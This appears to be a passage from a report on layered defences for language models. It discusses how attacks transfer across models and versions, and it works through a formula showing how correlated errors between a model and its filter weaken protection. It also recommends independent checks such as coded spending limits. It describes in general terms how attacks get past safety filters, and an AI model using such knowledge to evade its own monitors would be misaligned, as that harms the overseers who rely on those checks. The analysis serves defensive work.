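Models from different providers vary the most, because the providers differ in their training, filters and staff. However, the best models make correlated errors, and attacks that work on the strongest often work on the rest. A customer would therefore do better to measure how well attacks transfer between two models than to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

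Different versions of one model offer less protection. A new version often inherits its predecessor's weaknesses, as DeepSeek's did. GPT-Red's attacks also succeeded more often against older GPT-5 models, so keeping old versions in service can give attackers easier targets. Keeping them does protect against a faulty update, which is a good reason to release a new version to a few customers first.

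Layers within one system help most against misuse, because the attacker has to get past all of them. The second row of the earlier table then favours the defender, if the layers fail independently. A filter built from the same model it protects may miss the same requests that the model wrongly answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much it helps to choose a checker from a different family. They asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

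p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

By this formula, a more accurate filter can help more than one from a different model family. Suppose a model and a filter from the same family each fail on 10% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.36. Both will fail on the same attack 4.2% of the time. A filter from another family, with the same failure rate but a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%. A filter from the same family that failed on only 5% of attacks would reduce it to 2.9%. Gorbett and colleagues tested false statements, not attacks, so the correlations for a real filter could be higher or lower.

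A different kind of check may help more than adding another language model. Timm and colleagues recommend screening inputs and outputs separately, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity. Developers can also add rules in ordinary code, like the output filter that blocked exact copies of secrets. For example, a spending limit on an AI agent applies no matter what the agent has read.
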